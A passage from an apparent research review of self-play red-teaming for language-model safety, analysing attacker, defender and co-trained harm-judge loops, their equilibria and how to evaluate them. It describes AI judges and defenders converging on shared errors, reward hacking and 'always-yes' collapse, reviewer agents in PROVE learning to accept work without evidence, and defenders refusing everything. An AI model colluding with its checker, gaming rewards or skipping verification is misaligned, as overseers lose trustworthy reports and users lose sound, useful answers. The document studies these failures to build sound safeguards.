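The success rate may not reveal that attacks have collapsed to one template. In Tan and colleagues' ablation, the attacker that repeated a single template had the highest success rate on the weaker target. That attacker's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices were, collapsed during training. Developers can track entropy with almost no extra computation and without any verdicts from the judge.

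### Remedies, tested and borrowed

Developers have several ways to steady a loop, but much of the support for them comes from training with two parties.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it costs | Tested with a learning judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating updates | Outward spirals, and rewards that change in the middle of a phase | The players train on an outdated judge and may still circle | J-Zero and TriPlay-RL use it, but the theory comes from two-player games |
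| Slower judge updates | Rewards that change too fast to learn from | Errors stay open to exploitation for longer | Little direct evidence, and some practice points the other way |
| Replay of old cases | Forgetting, and the cycles it causes | Storage, training time and upkeep of old labels | Yes, in RARO, though without an attacker |
| Limits on drift | Spirals and sudden jumps | Less room to improve | J-Zero penalises drift in the players but not in the Judge |
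| Several opponents | Attacks that work on only one defender | Every added defender has to answer every attack | TriPlay-RL tested it for attack strength, not stability |
| Rollback | A bad update, or a defender that has over-exploited the judge | Lost training, and a need for a reliable way to spot the damage | Yes, in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, with one trained player |

Alternating updates aren't strictly necessary. RARO updates its policy and critic together in a single batch, and its rewards stayed stable on mathematics. Simultaneous updates are the worst choice in the xy game, but other features of language-model training can evidently compensate.

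Advice conflicts on how often to update the judge. A slow judge gives the players a steady target but leaves errors uncorrected for longer. In each round, TriPlay-RL trains the attacker for 200 steps before training the judge. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a scorer updated only once per policy step falls behind, which makes its rewards noisy and easy to exploit. Its method therefore updates the scorer several times per step, replays old examples and caps extreme rewards. Cai and colleagues balance the two roles by weighting their losses, with the critic's share set at half for number puzzles, two thirds for poetry and eight ninths for mathematics. On poetry, three weightings gave validation scores between 64.0 and 68.8, so the exact value may not matter much.

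Developers should probably roll back early. When Wolf and colleagues carried the chat model's weights from round to round, a model that had over-exploited an early reward model didn't recover, even though later reward models were better. Its average score from the larger reward model never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice, but it discards any useful training from the last round. Blending the old and new weights led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. The models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, so a larger defender might recover more easily.

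Stopping early is a milder version of the same remedy. Wen and colleagues planned 300 training steps for MAGIC and stopped at 200. Stopping early is simpler with a fixed judge like theirs, because a developer whose judge is also learning needs some other measure to choose the checkpoint. Cai and colleagues used measures they weren't training: an exact checker for mathematics and GPT-5 for poetry.

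Balduzzi and colleagues propose a further remedy, which adjusts each player's gradient to account for how it changes when the others move. This requires about two extra backward passes through the network. The adjustment made a small adversarial network converge quickly where ordinary simultaneous updates failed completely. Neither TriPlay-RL nor J-Zero uses it.

### A model and its skill bank

A related study, *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), found that training an AI agent alongside a skill bank can make the two depend on each other. A skill bank is a library of written instructions that the agent reads as it works. The training methods the study examined tend to keep a change to the bank only if it helps the current model.

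Their main theorem assumes that the final bank suits the final model at least as well as any rewritten version in some family, so it follows almost immediately that switching to another version in that family can't help and may hurt. The experiments are more informative. Across four methods and six settings, no type of rewriting improved success by more than noise, and the worst type lowered it by 5 to 13 percentage points. In one set of simulated household tasks, an agent succeeded 76.9% of the time with its own bank and 63.3% with no bank. When another model reworded the bank without changing its meaning, success fell to 64.3%, so nearly all of the bank's benefit was lost. Sensitivity to such changes grew during training in five of the six settings.

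Attackers and defenders are in the opposite position, because the attacker keeps whatever hurts the defender most. Feng and colleagues show that their theorem then reverses. If the attacker has found the worst attack in a family, no other attack in that family can do more damage to the current defender. They add that training the defender on this attack raises its worst-case performance. This is true only if the defender doesn't also get worse at resisting the other attacks, which could happen if it forgets. The reversed theorem describes the defender at only one moment, so it doesn't show that training settles.

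The judge fits neither version because its training rewards accuracy, not helping or hurting the defender. The defender also doesn't read the judge the way an agent reads its skill bank, so replacing the judge after training would change the defender's score but not its answers. The comparison becomes much closer if a developer keeps an update to the judge only when the defender's reward goes up or training looks smoother. That rule would favour judges that suit the current defender, whether or not they are accurate. A developer could avoid this by using only labelled answers to decide whether to keep each update.

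## Whether the parties can come to share an error

Training can also settle on a shared error. If the judge and the defender both come to treat some kind of harmful answer as safe, the rewards stay steady and nothing inside the loop changes them.

Collusion here means joint behaviour that gets the parties good scores but defeats the purpose of the arrangement. The parties don't have to intend it, agree to it or communicate. Two colleagues who approve each other's expense claims without reading them are colluding in this sense, even if neither has ever mentioned it.

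The attacker and the defender can't easily collude, because one gains what the other loses. But a judge that learns is rewarded for agreeing with its labels, so it can do well alongside either of them.

### When every verdict is "safe"

Suppose the judge trains on its own past verdicts and now gives every answer a harm score of 0. Its loss is zero because its scores match those verdicts. The defender's loss is also zero, the lowest possible when scores run from 0 to 1. The attacker gains only from a higher score, but no prompt can produce one. None of the three can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, even if the defender fully answers every harmful request.

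The state also persists under GRPO, because identical verdicts give the attacker and defender no training signal. The defender stops becoming safer, though it doesn't necessarily become more harmful.

Outside labels can break this. Let a share ρ of the judge's training examples carry correct outside labels, while the rest carry the judge's previous scores, and let q_t be the judge's score for harmful answers in round t. A judge trained with the usual loss for classifiers moves to the average of its labels:

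$$q_{t+1}=\rho+(1-\rho)\,q_t,\qquad\text{so from } q_0=0,\quad q_t=1-(1-\rho)^t$$

The judge's loss is no longer zero at "everything is safe", and each round of retraining moves it further away. With 10% outside labels, the score for harmful answers passes one half in round 7. With 1%, it takes until round 69. (The calculation assumes that the judge can recognise these answers as harmful and that the outside labels cover them.)

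The result changes if the loop rounds each old score to "safe" or "harmful" before reusing it. The score for harmful answers then rises to ρ in the first round, rounds back down to "safe", and never gets higher. The yes-or-no verdict never changes unless outside labels make up more than half of the examples of that kind. A developer could avoid this by giving outside labels more weight, or by discarding the judge's own labels wherever people have labelled similar answers.

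Some experimental evidence supports giving the judge a small amount of ground truth. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, rewarding it according to its own judgment of whether its answers were correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with emphatic claims that the answer was right. Adding three frozen judges from other model families didn't prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the true answer in 10% of cases did, and 1% worked nearly as well.

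Those true answers were used directly in the verdicts, whereas outside labels affect a co-trained judge only through retraining. The collapse may also have been ordinary reward hacking. In shorter runs, a frozen copy of the judge did about as well as one that changed along with the model.

### When every answer is "harmful"

In the opposite case, the judge labels every substantive answer harmful and the defender refuses everything. If the judge trains on its own verdicts, its loss is again zero. The defender can't do better than refusing, and the attacker gets no reward for any prompt because the defender always refuses.

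Outside labels help less once the defender refuses everything, because its exchanges then contain only refusals, which the judge correctly marks as safe. People could label every exchange and find no mistake in the judge's verdicts, so the judge needs substantive answers from another source.

TriPlay-RL has such a source, because Tan and colleagues train the judge on answers from all the defending models, including the two outside ones. The judge would still get substantive answers if its own defender stopped giving them. The harmless requests in Bullwinkel and colleagues' loop address the defender's side of the problem, as long as the judge can still recognise a helpful answer, which is easier to ensure with a fixed judge like theirs.

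### Two equilibria with the same score

A loop can reach the refuse-everything state even with a fixed judge. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, show that this state is an equilibrium of a simplified version of Self-RedTeam's game, in which a refusal scores 0 and only unsafe answers score less. Here, a prompt is malicious if no answer to it can score above 0.

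If the attacker sends only malicious prompts, a defender that always refuses scores 0 and can't do better. The attacker can't push a refusing defender below 0, so neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

An oracle in place of this defender would give the best possible answer to every prompt and help whenever helping is safe. The attacker's best reply would still be to send only malicious prompts, since any other prompt would give the defender a positive score, and the average reward would again be 0. The two defenders differ on harmless prompts, which the attacker no longer sends. Liu and colleagues' guarantee of safety at equilibrium holds for both, so it doesn't distinguish a useful defender from a useless one.

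Self-RedTeam's real training makes the useless equilibrium harder to reach, because refusing harmless requests lowers the defender's reward. Its 3-billion-parameter defender became slightly more cautious but remained far from refusing everything. It complied with 93.2% of XSTest's harmless requests after training, compared with 96.0% before.

### What shared weights do to an attacker

The other argument in *The Attacker in the Mirror* concerns Self-RedTeam's use of one set of weights θ for both roles. Let r be the defender's reward, high for safe answers. Each role's update pushes on the text that role wrote:

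$$g_D=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad g_A=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

If the defender takes a small step of size η along g_D, the attacker's average reward changes by about

$$\Delta J_A\approx-\,\eta\,\|g_D\|^2+\eta\,\langle g_A,g_D\rangle$$

The squared term is the loss that any attacker suffers when its opponent improves. The inner product ⟨g_A, g_D⟩ measures how far the two updates point the same way, and it appears only because the roles share weights. If it is positive, training the defender also sharpens the attacks. If it is negative, training the defender blunts them. (La Malfa and colleagues write the inner product with the full gradients of both objectives. In a zero-sum game those are exact opposites, so their product can never be positive. Splitting the gradient by role seems closer to what they mean.)

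They argue that parts of the update conflict. After a successful attack, one part makes the prompt more likely, while another changes the same weights to make the harmful answer less likely. The model may then settle into what they call self-consistency, where it no longer produces attacks that its own defence can't handle. This only partly fits the definition of collusion, because the weak attacks make the defender look safe but also lower the attacker's reward.

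### Separate adapters on a frozen base

To fix this, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play freezes the base model and gives each role its own adapter, a set of added trainable weights. The adapters increase the model's size by about 1% to 3%. Since the roles no longer share any trainable weights, the inner product drops out. The judge used during training is WildGuard, as in Self-RedTeam, and it stays fixed.

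To compare the two methods, La Malfa and colleagues gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to disguise, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers. In cross-play, each method's attacker faced the other method's defender:

| Attacker | Success against the untrained model | Success in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, shared weights | 18% | 6% |
| 3 billion, separate adapters | 35% | 17% |
| 7 billion, shared weights | 9% | 6% |
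| 7 billion, separate adapters | 24% | 18% |

The attackers with separate adapters were clearly stronger, but we can't tell from cross-play alone whether their defenders were stronger too, because a better attacker would produce the same gap. Against the untrained model, these attackers succeeded two to three times as often as the shared-weight attackers, which accounts for most of the threefold difference in cross-play. At the smaller model size, the shared-weight attacker often wrote notes about improving a prompt instead of writing one, which is a more basic failure than a lack of adversarial pressure.

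Stronger attackers didn't reliably produce safer defenders. On HarmBench, attack success against the 3-billion-parameter defender was 8.8% with separate adapters and 15.6% with shared weights. The methods tied at 7 billion parameters, and at 14 billion the shared-weight defender did better, at 5.6% compared with 9.3%. Adapters can also be unstable. One 7-billion-parameter run with larger adapters collapsed, and its HarmBench attack success rose to 98.4%. Because Self-RedTeam trains the whole model, the comparison changes both whether the roles share weights and how much of the model is trained. A run in which both roles share one adapter would isolate the effect of separating them.

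### A judge from the same base model

La Malfa and colleagues never train their judge, so extending this argument to the judge is an inference. If the defender and judge shared weights, an update could raise the defender's reward by making the judge more lenient, without improving the defender's answers. TriPlay-RL avoids this by training three separate copies of one base model. But the copies start with the same weights, so if the base model fails to recognise some kind of harm, the defender may produce it and the judge may accept it from the first round.

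Tan and colleagues leave open whether one shared model could serve as attacker, defender and judge. They expect that training the model to attack would make it less safe, and that training it to defend would weaken its attacks. Having the judge share the same weights looks even riskier, because the judge sets the rewards.

Experiments outside safety support both parts of this inference. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to follow instructions and used the same model to check its answers against a list of requirements. The model's score on an exact, rule-based test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. The paper attributes this to "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves nearly everything. When the starting model served as a separate, untrained judge, the score was still 73.8% after 200 steps. The runs differ in length, but the contrast suggests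 that the drop came from letting training change the judge through the shared weights.

Dash and colleagues stabilised the shared model by adding labelled examples for the judge, the model's own recent answers, and a penalty for approving items in answers that failed overall. The score then reached 77.0% after 100 steps. A separate judge with 20 billion parameters reached 82.4% after 200 steps, but it was also a stronger model.

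Separate weights don't remove an error that models already share. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about school mathematics. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the wrong answers than before, so at least part of the rise came from the wrong answers becoming more convincing rather than from the judge becoming more lenient.

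Other models also accepted the wrong answers. In one run, a Llama judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree still let through 55% of wrong answers. Zhou had suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and with normal reasoning the gap between approval and accuracy was only 9 to 13 percentage points. Still, the experiment is a reason not to rely on a judge from another model family, especially as safety judges are known to share errors.

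In Zhou's experiments, making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. A harm judge has no answer of its own to commit to, but a developer could have it write down what a harmful reply to the request would contain before it reads the defender's reply. The experiments used problems with definite answers and did not test whether this would help.

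The danger grows if training rewards agreement directly. *Consistency-Driven Co-Evolution for Self-Supervised Cross-Representation Learning* (2026) trains two models partly on whether their outputs match. To stop them agreeing on wrong outputs, it gives one model a weight of 0.7 for grounding its own output and only 0.05 for each of two kinds of agreement with the other. A party that chooses the training examples can also increase the danger. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) warns that a model that sets problems can come to amplify the false signal its partner learns from. An attacker has a similar influence over a co-trained judge, because the attacker's prompts determine much of the judge's training data.

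### Rewards from trivial cases

A judge can also score well because its cases have become easy. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) train one model both to write programs and to compare them in pairs. Test cases determine which programs are correct, so the labels don't come from the model. They still report that under naive joint training the generator and verifier "collude to maximize reward without improving actual capabilities".

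Singh and colleagues describe a "Safe Bet Collapse", in which the verifier gives every program a middling score. Let v be its score between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a faulty one. If the reward were 1 − |v − y|, a score of 0.5 would always earn 0.5. When half the programs are correct and the verifier can't tell which, any other score also averages 0.5, so confident scores would earn no more than middling ones. Singh and colleagues therefore give a reward only when v is within 0.2 of y, so that a middling score earns nothing and a confident one earns something whenever it is right.

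The Empty Solution Loop involves both the generator and the verifier. When both programs in a pair fail, the generator earns 0 whether they are nearly right or empty, but empty ones are much easier for the verifier to reject. The combined reward is therefore higher if the programs are empty. The generator's own reward doesn't include the verifier's, so any pressure towards empty programs must act through their shared weights. The remedy is a pairing rule that trains the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program, so two empty programs earn nothing for either role.

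The main text of *V1* describes both collapses but gives no figures for either, so it is hard to say how quickly or how often they happen. With the rules in place, the jointly trained model's first-attempt success rate was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only to write programs. Joint training can therefore work well when tests determine whether a program is correct.

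One-line refusals are the harm judge's equivalent of empty programs. If the defender refuses everything, the judge can judge every answer correctly without learning anything about harm. A comparable pairing rule would train the judge only on batches that, according to outside labels, contain both harmful answers and substantive harmless ones. This is an extrapolation from code, where labels are far more reliable.

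### How reviewers learn to stop checking

Collusion doesn't require training. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two AI agents that complete tasks over ten episodes and check each other's work after each one. An agent may accept the other's work only after receiving its complete log, and must otherwise reject it. The logs usually run to thousands of characters, but each agent can send only about a thousand per episode, so following the rule means rejecting every time.

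The agents' reward depends on whether each verdict matches the actual quality of the work. If the other agent is right with probability p, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). The agents are right about 87% of the time, so accepting blindly earns 8.7 points and following the rule earns 1.3.

Untrained Qwen3.6-27B agents followed the rule in the first episode. After being told repeatedly that their rejections were wrong, they wrote themselves notes that loosened it. Both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of all episodes, and every pair eventually settled into doing so. On the same tasks, the rates for ten models in an earlier study by Shi and colleagues ranged from 14% to 85%. None of this required an intent to deceive, and most of the accepted work was sound. But the agents had stopped checking, and they accepted faulty work in 10.5% of their verdicts.

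The obvious fix is an extra penalty for accepting faulty work. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the extra penalty c discourages blind acceptance only when

$$c>\frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

c has to exceed about 11 when p = 0.87 and 36 when p = 0.95, so blind acceptance becomes harder to deter as the other agent gets better.

PROVE instead rewards verdicts based on evidence. Accepting without the log earns −1, rejecting without it earns 0, and a correct verdict based on the complete log earns +1. After fewer than 200 training interactions, both agents accepted without the log in only 1.0% of episodes, and they solved their own tasks about as often as before. One trained agent was enough to prevent most of the collusion. When paired with an untrained partner, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

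A harm judge could face similar pressure even with perfect labels. If 95% of the defender's answers are safe and the judge can't tell which ones are harmful, "safe" is its best guess every time. The parallel with PROVE is limited because PROVE's agents review each other, whereas a defender never scores its judge. Luo and colleagues also say their method doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, which probably excludes most policies on harmful content.

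Once such a habit forms, removing the reward may not end it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) told pairs of agents that were already accepting unverified work that the reward had stopped. They still accepted it in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. When a new agent replaced one of the two, the remaining agent usually kept accepting unverified work, but the new agent never did unless the reward continued. Letting the agents send the full evidence ended the collusion at once. These agents' habit was stored in their recorded history, so a judge with the habit in its weights might behave differently.

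### Seen elsewhere, possible here

The failures with experimental support all come from other settings. The last column gives the version that might appear in red-teaming.

| Failure | Evidence | Possible form in a harm loop |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights make the judge lenient | Measured in instruction-following by Dash and colleagues | One model writes harmful answers and learns to approve them |
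| Separate judges accept the same errors | Measured in mathematics by Zhou | The judge and the panel that labels its data pass the same harmful answers |
| Both roles profit from trivial cases | Reported in programming by Singh and colleagues | The defender refuses everything and the judge is always right |
| Reviewers stop asking for evidence | Measured in peer review by Luo and colleagues | The judge passes any answer from a defender that is usually safe |
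| A judge's own verdicts keep it at "all safe" | Follows from the calculation above | The defender's harmful answers never lose reward |

Collusion has not been shown in any of the loops discussed so far that train an attacker, a defender and a harm judge. TriPlay-RL is the closest candidate, but its panel of outside models rules out the simplest case, in which the judge learns only from itself. GPT-5.2, which took no part in the training, scored the finished attackers, and its scores still showed large gains, so those gains weren't merely errors that the attacker had learned to elicit from the co-trained judge. That check covers the attacker, though, and a lenient judge would more naturally collude with the defender.

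## How to tell what has changed

If a judge and a defender come to share an error, the attack success rate can fall even though the answers are no safer. Once the judge can change, a lower rate may mean that the defender is safer, the attacker is weaker, the judge is more lenient, or several of these at once. A more accurate judge can also lower the rate by flagging fewer harmless answers as harmful.

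### Scoring the old answers again

A developer who saves every answer can measure the judge's part by scoring the same answers with both judges. Suppose a loop reports a success rate of 30% in round 1 and 12% in round 5, and the developer retrained the judge in between. Scoring each round's answers with the other judge fills in the rest of this table:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Round-1 answers | 30% | 20% |
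| Round-5 answers | 18% | 12% |

The reported rate falls by 18 points. If the developer changes the judge first, the rate drops by 10 points on the round-1 answers, and changing the answers then lowers it by another 8. If the developer changes the answers first, that lowers the rate by 12 points, and changing the judge lowers it by another 6.

Both calculations are right. They differ because the new judge flags a third fewer answers than the old one in either round, and a third of 30 is 10 points while a third of 18 is 6. In either order, at least 6 points of the drop come from the judge and at least 8 from the answers. The remaining 4 depend on both changes. Averaging the two orders gives 8 points for the judge and 10 for the answers, but the full table is more informative than any single split.

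The proportions match here only because the example is simple. If the two judges differed by a third in round 1 and by much more in round 5, the defender might have learned to write answers that one judge wrongly passes. Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o showed this pattern earlier, agreeing about an untrained model but disagreeing about the trained versions.

Re-scoring doesn't show which judge is right. In round 1, the old judge alone flags at least 10 of every 100 answers, and people should label those. If most are harmless, the new judge has corrected false positives and the original 30% was too high. If most are harmful, the new judge is more lenient.

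Even the fall from 20% to 12% under one judge can mislead, because that judge may make different errors on the two sets of answers. The formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for the expected success rate can be rearranged to estimate the true rate α:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose the measured attack success rate (ASR) falls from 20% in round 1 to 12% in round 5. Judged against human labels, the new judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones in round 1, but catches only 70% and wrongly flags 2% in round 5. Correcting for these errors gives estimated true rates of 17.6% and 14.7%, a fall of about 3 points instead of 8.

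Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. In a training loop, that means reporting them for each round. They cite evidence that measured attack success rates fall as the target's answers get longer, plausibly because the judge's errors depend on length. A defender whose answers grow longer during training could therefore look safer than it is.

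### Replaying the attacks

The round-5 answers come from a new defender facing new attacks. Re-scoring can't separate the two, because it uses only answers that already exist. The developer also has to run the old attacks against the new defender and the new attacks against the old one, then score everything with the same judge. Here are two sets of results that would both produce the fall from 20% to 12%:

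| Attacks | Defender | If the defender improved | If the attacker weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Round 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Round 1 | Round 5 | 5% | 19% |
| Round 5 | Round 1 | 35% | 13% |
| Round 5 | Round 5 | 12% | 12% |

In the first case, the new defender stops most of the old attacks, and the rate stays as high as 12% only because the attacker has improved too. In the second case, the old attacks still work almost as well as before.

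How quickly attack success falls is also a poor guide to what has changed. *CoDeL* (2026) trains AI agents to resist prompt injection. When the attacker and defender both evolved, attack success fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. Against a fixed set of attacks, it fell from 40.4% to 4.5% in only three rounds, because the defender soon had nothing more to learn from them. When the defender was frozen, attack success rose from 27.3% to 66.2%.

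An attacker can also stop attacking. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter attacker for multi-turn conversations. In 30-turn trial runs, it gradually dropped its goal and began thanking the target for its "thoughtful insights". In the main test, which ran for up to ten turns, it refused three times to write an attack, each time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those turns still counted, which made Gemini look more resistant than the evidence supported.

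*ACEA* reports an extreme example, in which a minimal defence placed in front of a model had a perfect record over thirty rounds. The defence blocked nothing, because the model refused every request on its own. Running the same attacks without the defence shows that it made no difference.

Researchers who evolve competing programs faced this problem long ago. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) call graphs of success against current opponents "effectively meaningless" as a record of progress, because the opponents keep changing. They examine a 1995 remedy that plays the best program of each generation against its opponent's ancestors and shades a grid with the results. Steady progress should produce a smooth gradation, and regular cycling should produce diagonal bands. Of 22 published grids, eight showed progress, none showed regular bands, and ten showed an irregular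 tartan pattern. In simulations of rock–paper–scissors, both irregular cycling and random drift could produce the tartan pattern, so replaying past opponents doesn't always show what went wrong.

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a grid for a guardrail that approves or rejects an AI agent's actions. Attacker and guardrail improve by revising written instructions, and a program checks what happened, so no judge changes during the process. Averaged over all the saved attackers, the attackers' success rate fell from 51.0% to 32.7% after two guardrail updates. Two further updates brought no improvement, and the researchers deployed the earlier version. The newest attacker was the strongest against only one of the five guardrails, which is a good reason to keep older attackers. However, these results come from 65 training tasks, so one task is worth about 1.5 percentage points.

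Replaying saved text takes little compute, but the attacker wrote that text for an older defender. In a conversation, the later turns also respond to answers that the new defender may never give. Running the saved attacker again, against the new defender, is therefore a harder test. Neither method covers attacks that the loop never discovered. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to hide and find security flaws in code, adds an attacker from outside the loop. The paper warns that a defender's reward keeps rising after its own attacker has stopped improving.

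### Labels kept out of training

People can label a random sample of each round's answers, and those labels can be used to estimate the harm rate without relying on either judge. The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 answers from each round, a fall from 20% to 12% has a margin of error of about 10 points. With 300 from each, the margin is about 6 points.

These labels must stay out of the judge's training and any tuning of its instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a code-quality judge's agreement fell from 80% on the 15 projects used to tune it to 51.9% on the full set of 54, which included those 15. It probably did even worse on the new projects alone. If it still matched the labels on 12 of the original 15, it matched them on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. But people had scored only the first 15, and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the rest, so some of the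 drop may come from the labels.

The same paper suggests a test for leaks. One set of 47 contract cases accidentally included a reference answer that no honest analysis would produce. An agent matched all 47 reference answers because it had found and copied the stored ones. Without access to the answer files, it scored 68.1%. A developer could similarly plant a few wrong labels in a set of harm labels and leave them out of the accuracy calculation. A judge that agrees with most of these wrong labels has probably seen the label set.

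A fixed set can reveal forgetting but will miss new exploits, so it needs fresh answers from every round. Human annotators also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its outside annotators had to pass a ten-question quiz, and that when the researchers rechecked 90 of their labels, the two groups agreed on whether the answer was harmful in 95% of cases. That agreement is good, but once only a few percent of a defender's answers are harmful, there could be as many labelling errors as harmful answers.

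### A judge from another model family

An audit judge can score far more answers than people can. Pahwa and colleagues also applied their method to jailbreaks, training a guard model with a HarmBench classifier as the judge. When a different judge scored the results, the guard cut attack success from 36.0% to 4.6%, while WildGuard cut it to 8.9%. This is better evidence than scores from the training judge would be, although both judges may pass some of the same harmful answers.

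The audit judge needs to stay frozen too, and the developer shouldn't use it to choose which checkpoint to keep. Choosing checkpoints this way will favour defenders that exploit the audit judge's errors, even though that judge never supplies a reward.

In *ADVERSA*, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 served as both targets and judges in 15 conversations, and scored each answer from 1 to 5. Depending on the pair, two judges gave the same score in 41% to 60% of rounds. That is low, since judges who picked scores at random, but used each score as often as the panel did, would agree about 38% of the time.

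The attack success rate was steadier than those figures suggest. In a longer version of the paper, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) explains that the judges mostly disagreed over whether a response was a flat refusal, which scores 1, or a refusal that acknowledges the topic, which scores 2. An attack counted as successful only if at least two of the three judges gave it 4 or more, and all three did so for each of the four successful attacks. The disagreements would matter more in training, because GRPO can turn a one-point difference between two refusals into a large update.

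The judges also gave their own model's answers a slightly higher average score (1.87) than other models' answers (1.76), but Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues say the sample is too small to draw a conclusion. They ran each pairing of target and goal only once and compared the judges only with one another, so agreement between the judges is little evidence that their scores are accurate.

When the training judge and the audit judge disagree about an answer, a human reviewer should decide. To catch errors that both judges make, reviewers also need to check some answers the judges agree on, mixed in with the disputed ones so that reviewers can't tell which are which.

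### Testing on harmless requests

None of these checks would catch a defender that refuses everything, because refusals are safe under any judge. Man and colleagues score their guardrail separately on harmless tasks because rejecting everything would otherwise appear optimal. Agents completed 81.5% to 85.6% of those tasks across all the versions, so the guardrail hadn't become safer by blocking ordinary work.

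A standard set of harmless requests can miss narrower kinds of over-refusal, such as the wariness of fiction and role-play in *CHASE*'s defender. To catch these, the developer of a chat model could put a harmless request in the same disguise as each attack. *FORK*'s training tasks use a similar approach, pairing each harmful goal with a harmless one in the same setting. People should also check whether the answers are useful, since a defender can be unhelpful without refusing outright.

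### An experiment to decide the question

The most useful experiment would train the same attacker and defender under four arrangements, with the same starting weights and requests. It would include the frozen-judge run missing from TriPlay-RL and directly test what ARES's results only suggest.

| Arrangement | Judge during training | Use of outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge | Never changes | All before training, on answers from a short pilot run |
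| Fixed judge with filters | Never changes, but developers add filters as they find exploits | Some before training, the rest to find exploits and test filters |
| Co-trained judge | Updates in every round | Small batches from each round |
| Staged repair | Updates at a few pauses, if it passes a test | Large batches at each pause |

Every arrangement gets the same number of labels. Otherwise an updated judge might do better only because it learned from more correct verdicts, a problem that also affected Cooper's comparison in mathematics. The computing budget should include training and testing the judge, so that an attacker and defender facing a fixed judge can train for longer.

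Each arrangement needs several runs with different random seeds, because a single run can collapse or do well by chance. Five runs of each would make 20 in total. At the scale of Self-RedTeam, these would take roughly 40 to 80 hours on one machine with four H200 GPUs, plus the time spent on the judges.

All 20 finished defenders should then face the same attacks, drawn from the final attackers of every arrangement, saved earlier attackers, and an attacker that took no part in training. This way, a defender would gain no advantage from having trained against a weak attacker.

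People would label 300 randomly chosen answers from each defender without knowing which arrangement produced them. That makes 6,000 answers, slightly fewer than *A Coin Flip for Safety* used, but two people should label each one. The annotators should see the original request as well as the answer, so that they know what the attacker wanted even if the attack disguised it. They would also rate answers to harmless requests, and a lower harm rate would count as an improvement only if over-refusal hadn't risen.

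If about 15% of answers are harmful and the true rate typically varies by 3 points across runs of the same kind, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. It would miss a true difference of 5 points roughly half the time, so reliably detecting a difference that small would take more runs.

The results would favor a fixed judge if the defenders trained with it were about as safe as the others and its verdicts matched the human labels as well late in training as early on. If filters made those defenders clearly safer, and as safe as the ones trained with updated judges, developers would have good reason to improve the checks rather than update the judge.

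Co-training would need to produce safer defenders than staged repair and both fixed arrangements, and its judge would need to be more accurate on late answers. Its worst runs would matter as much as its average, since a developer may have the budget for only one run. Staged repair would come out ahead if it beat both fixed arrangements and also either beat co-training outright or matched its average with fewer bad runs.

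If co-training did win, a follow-up could test why by freezing the final co-trained judge and training a new attacker and defender against it from scratch. If the new defender were just as safe, the advantage would have come from having a better judge, and co-training would be only one way to get such a judge.
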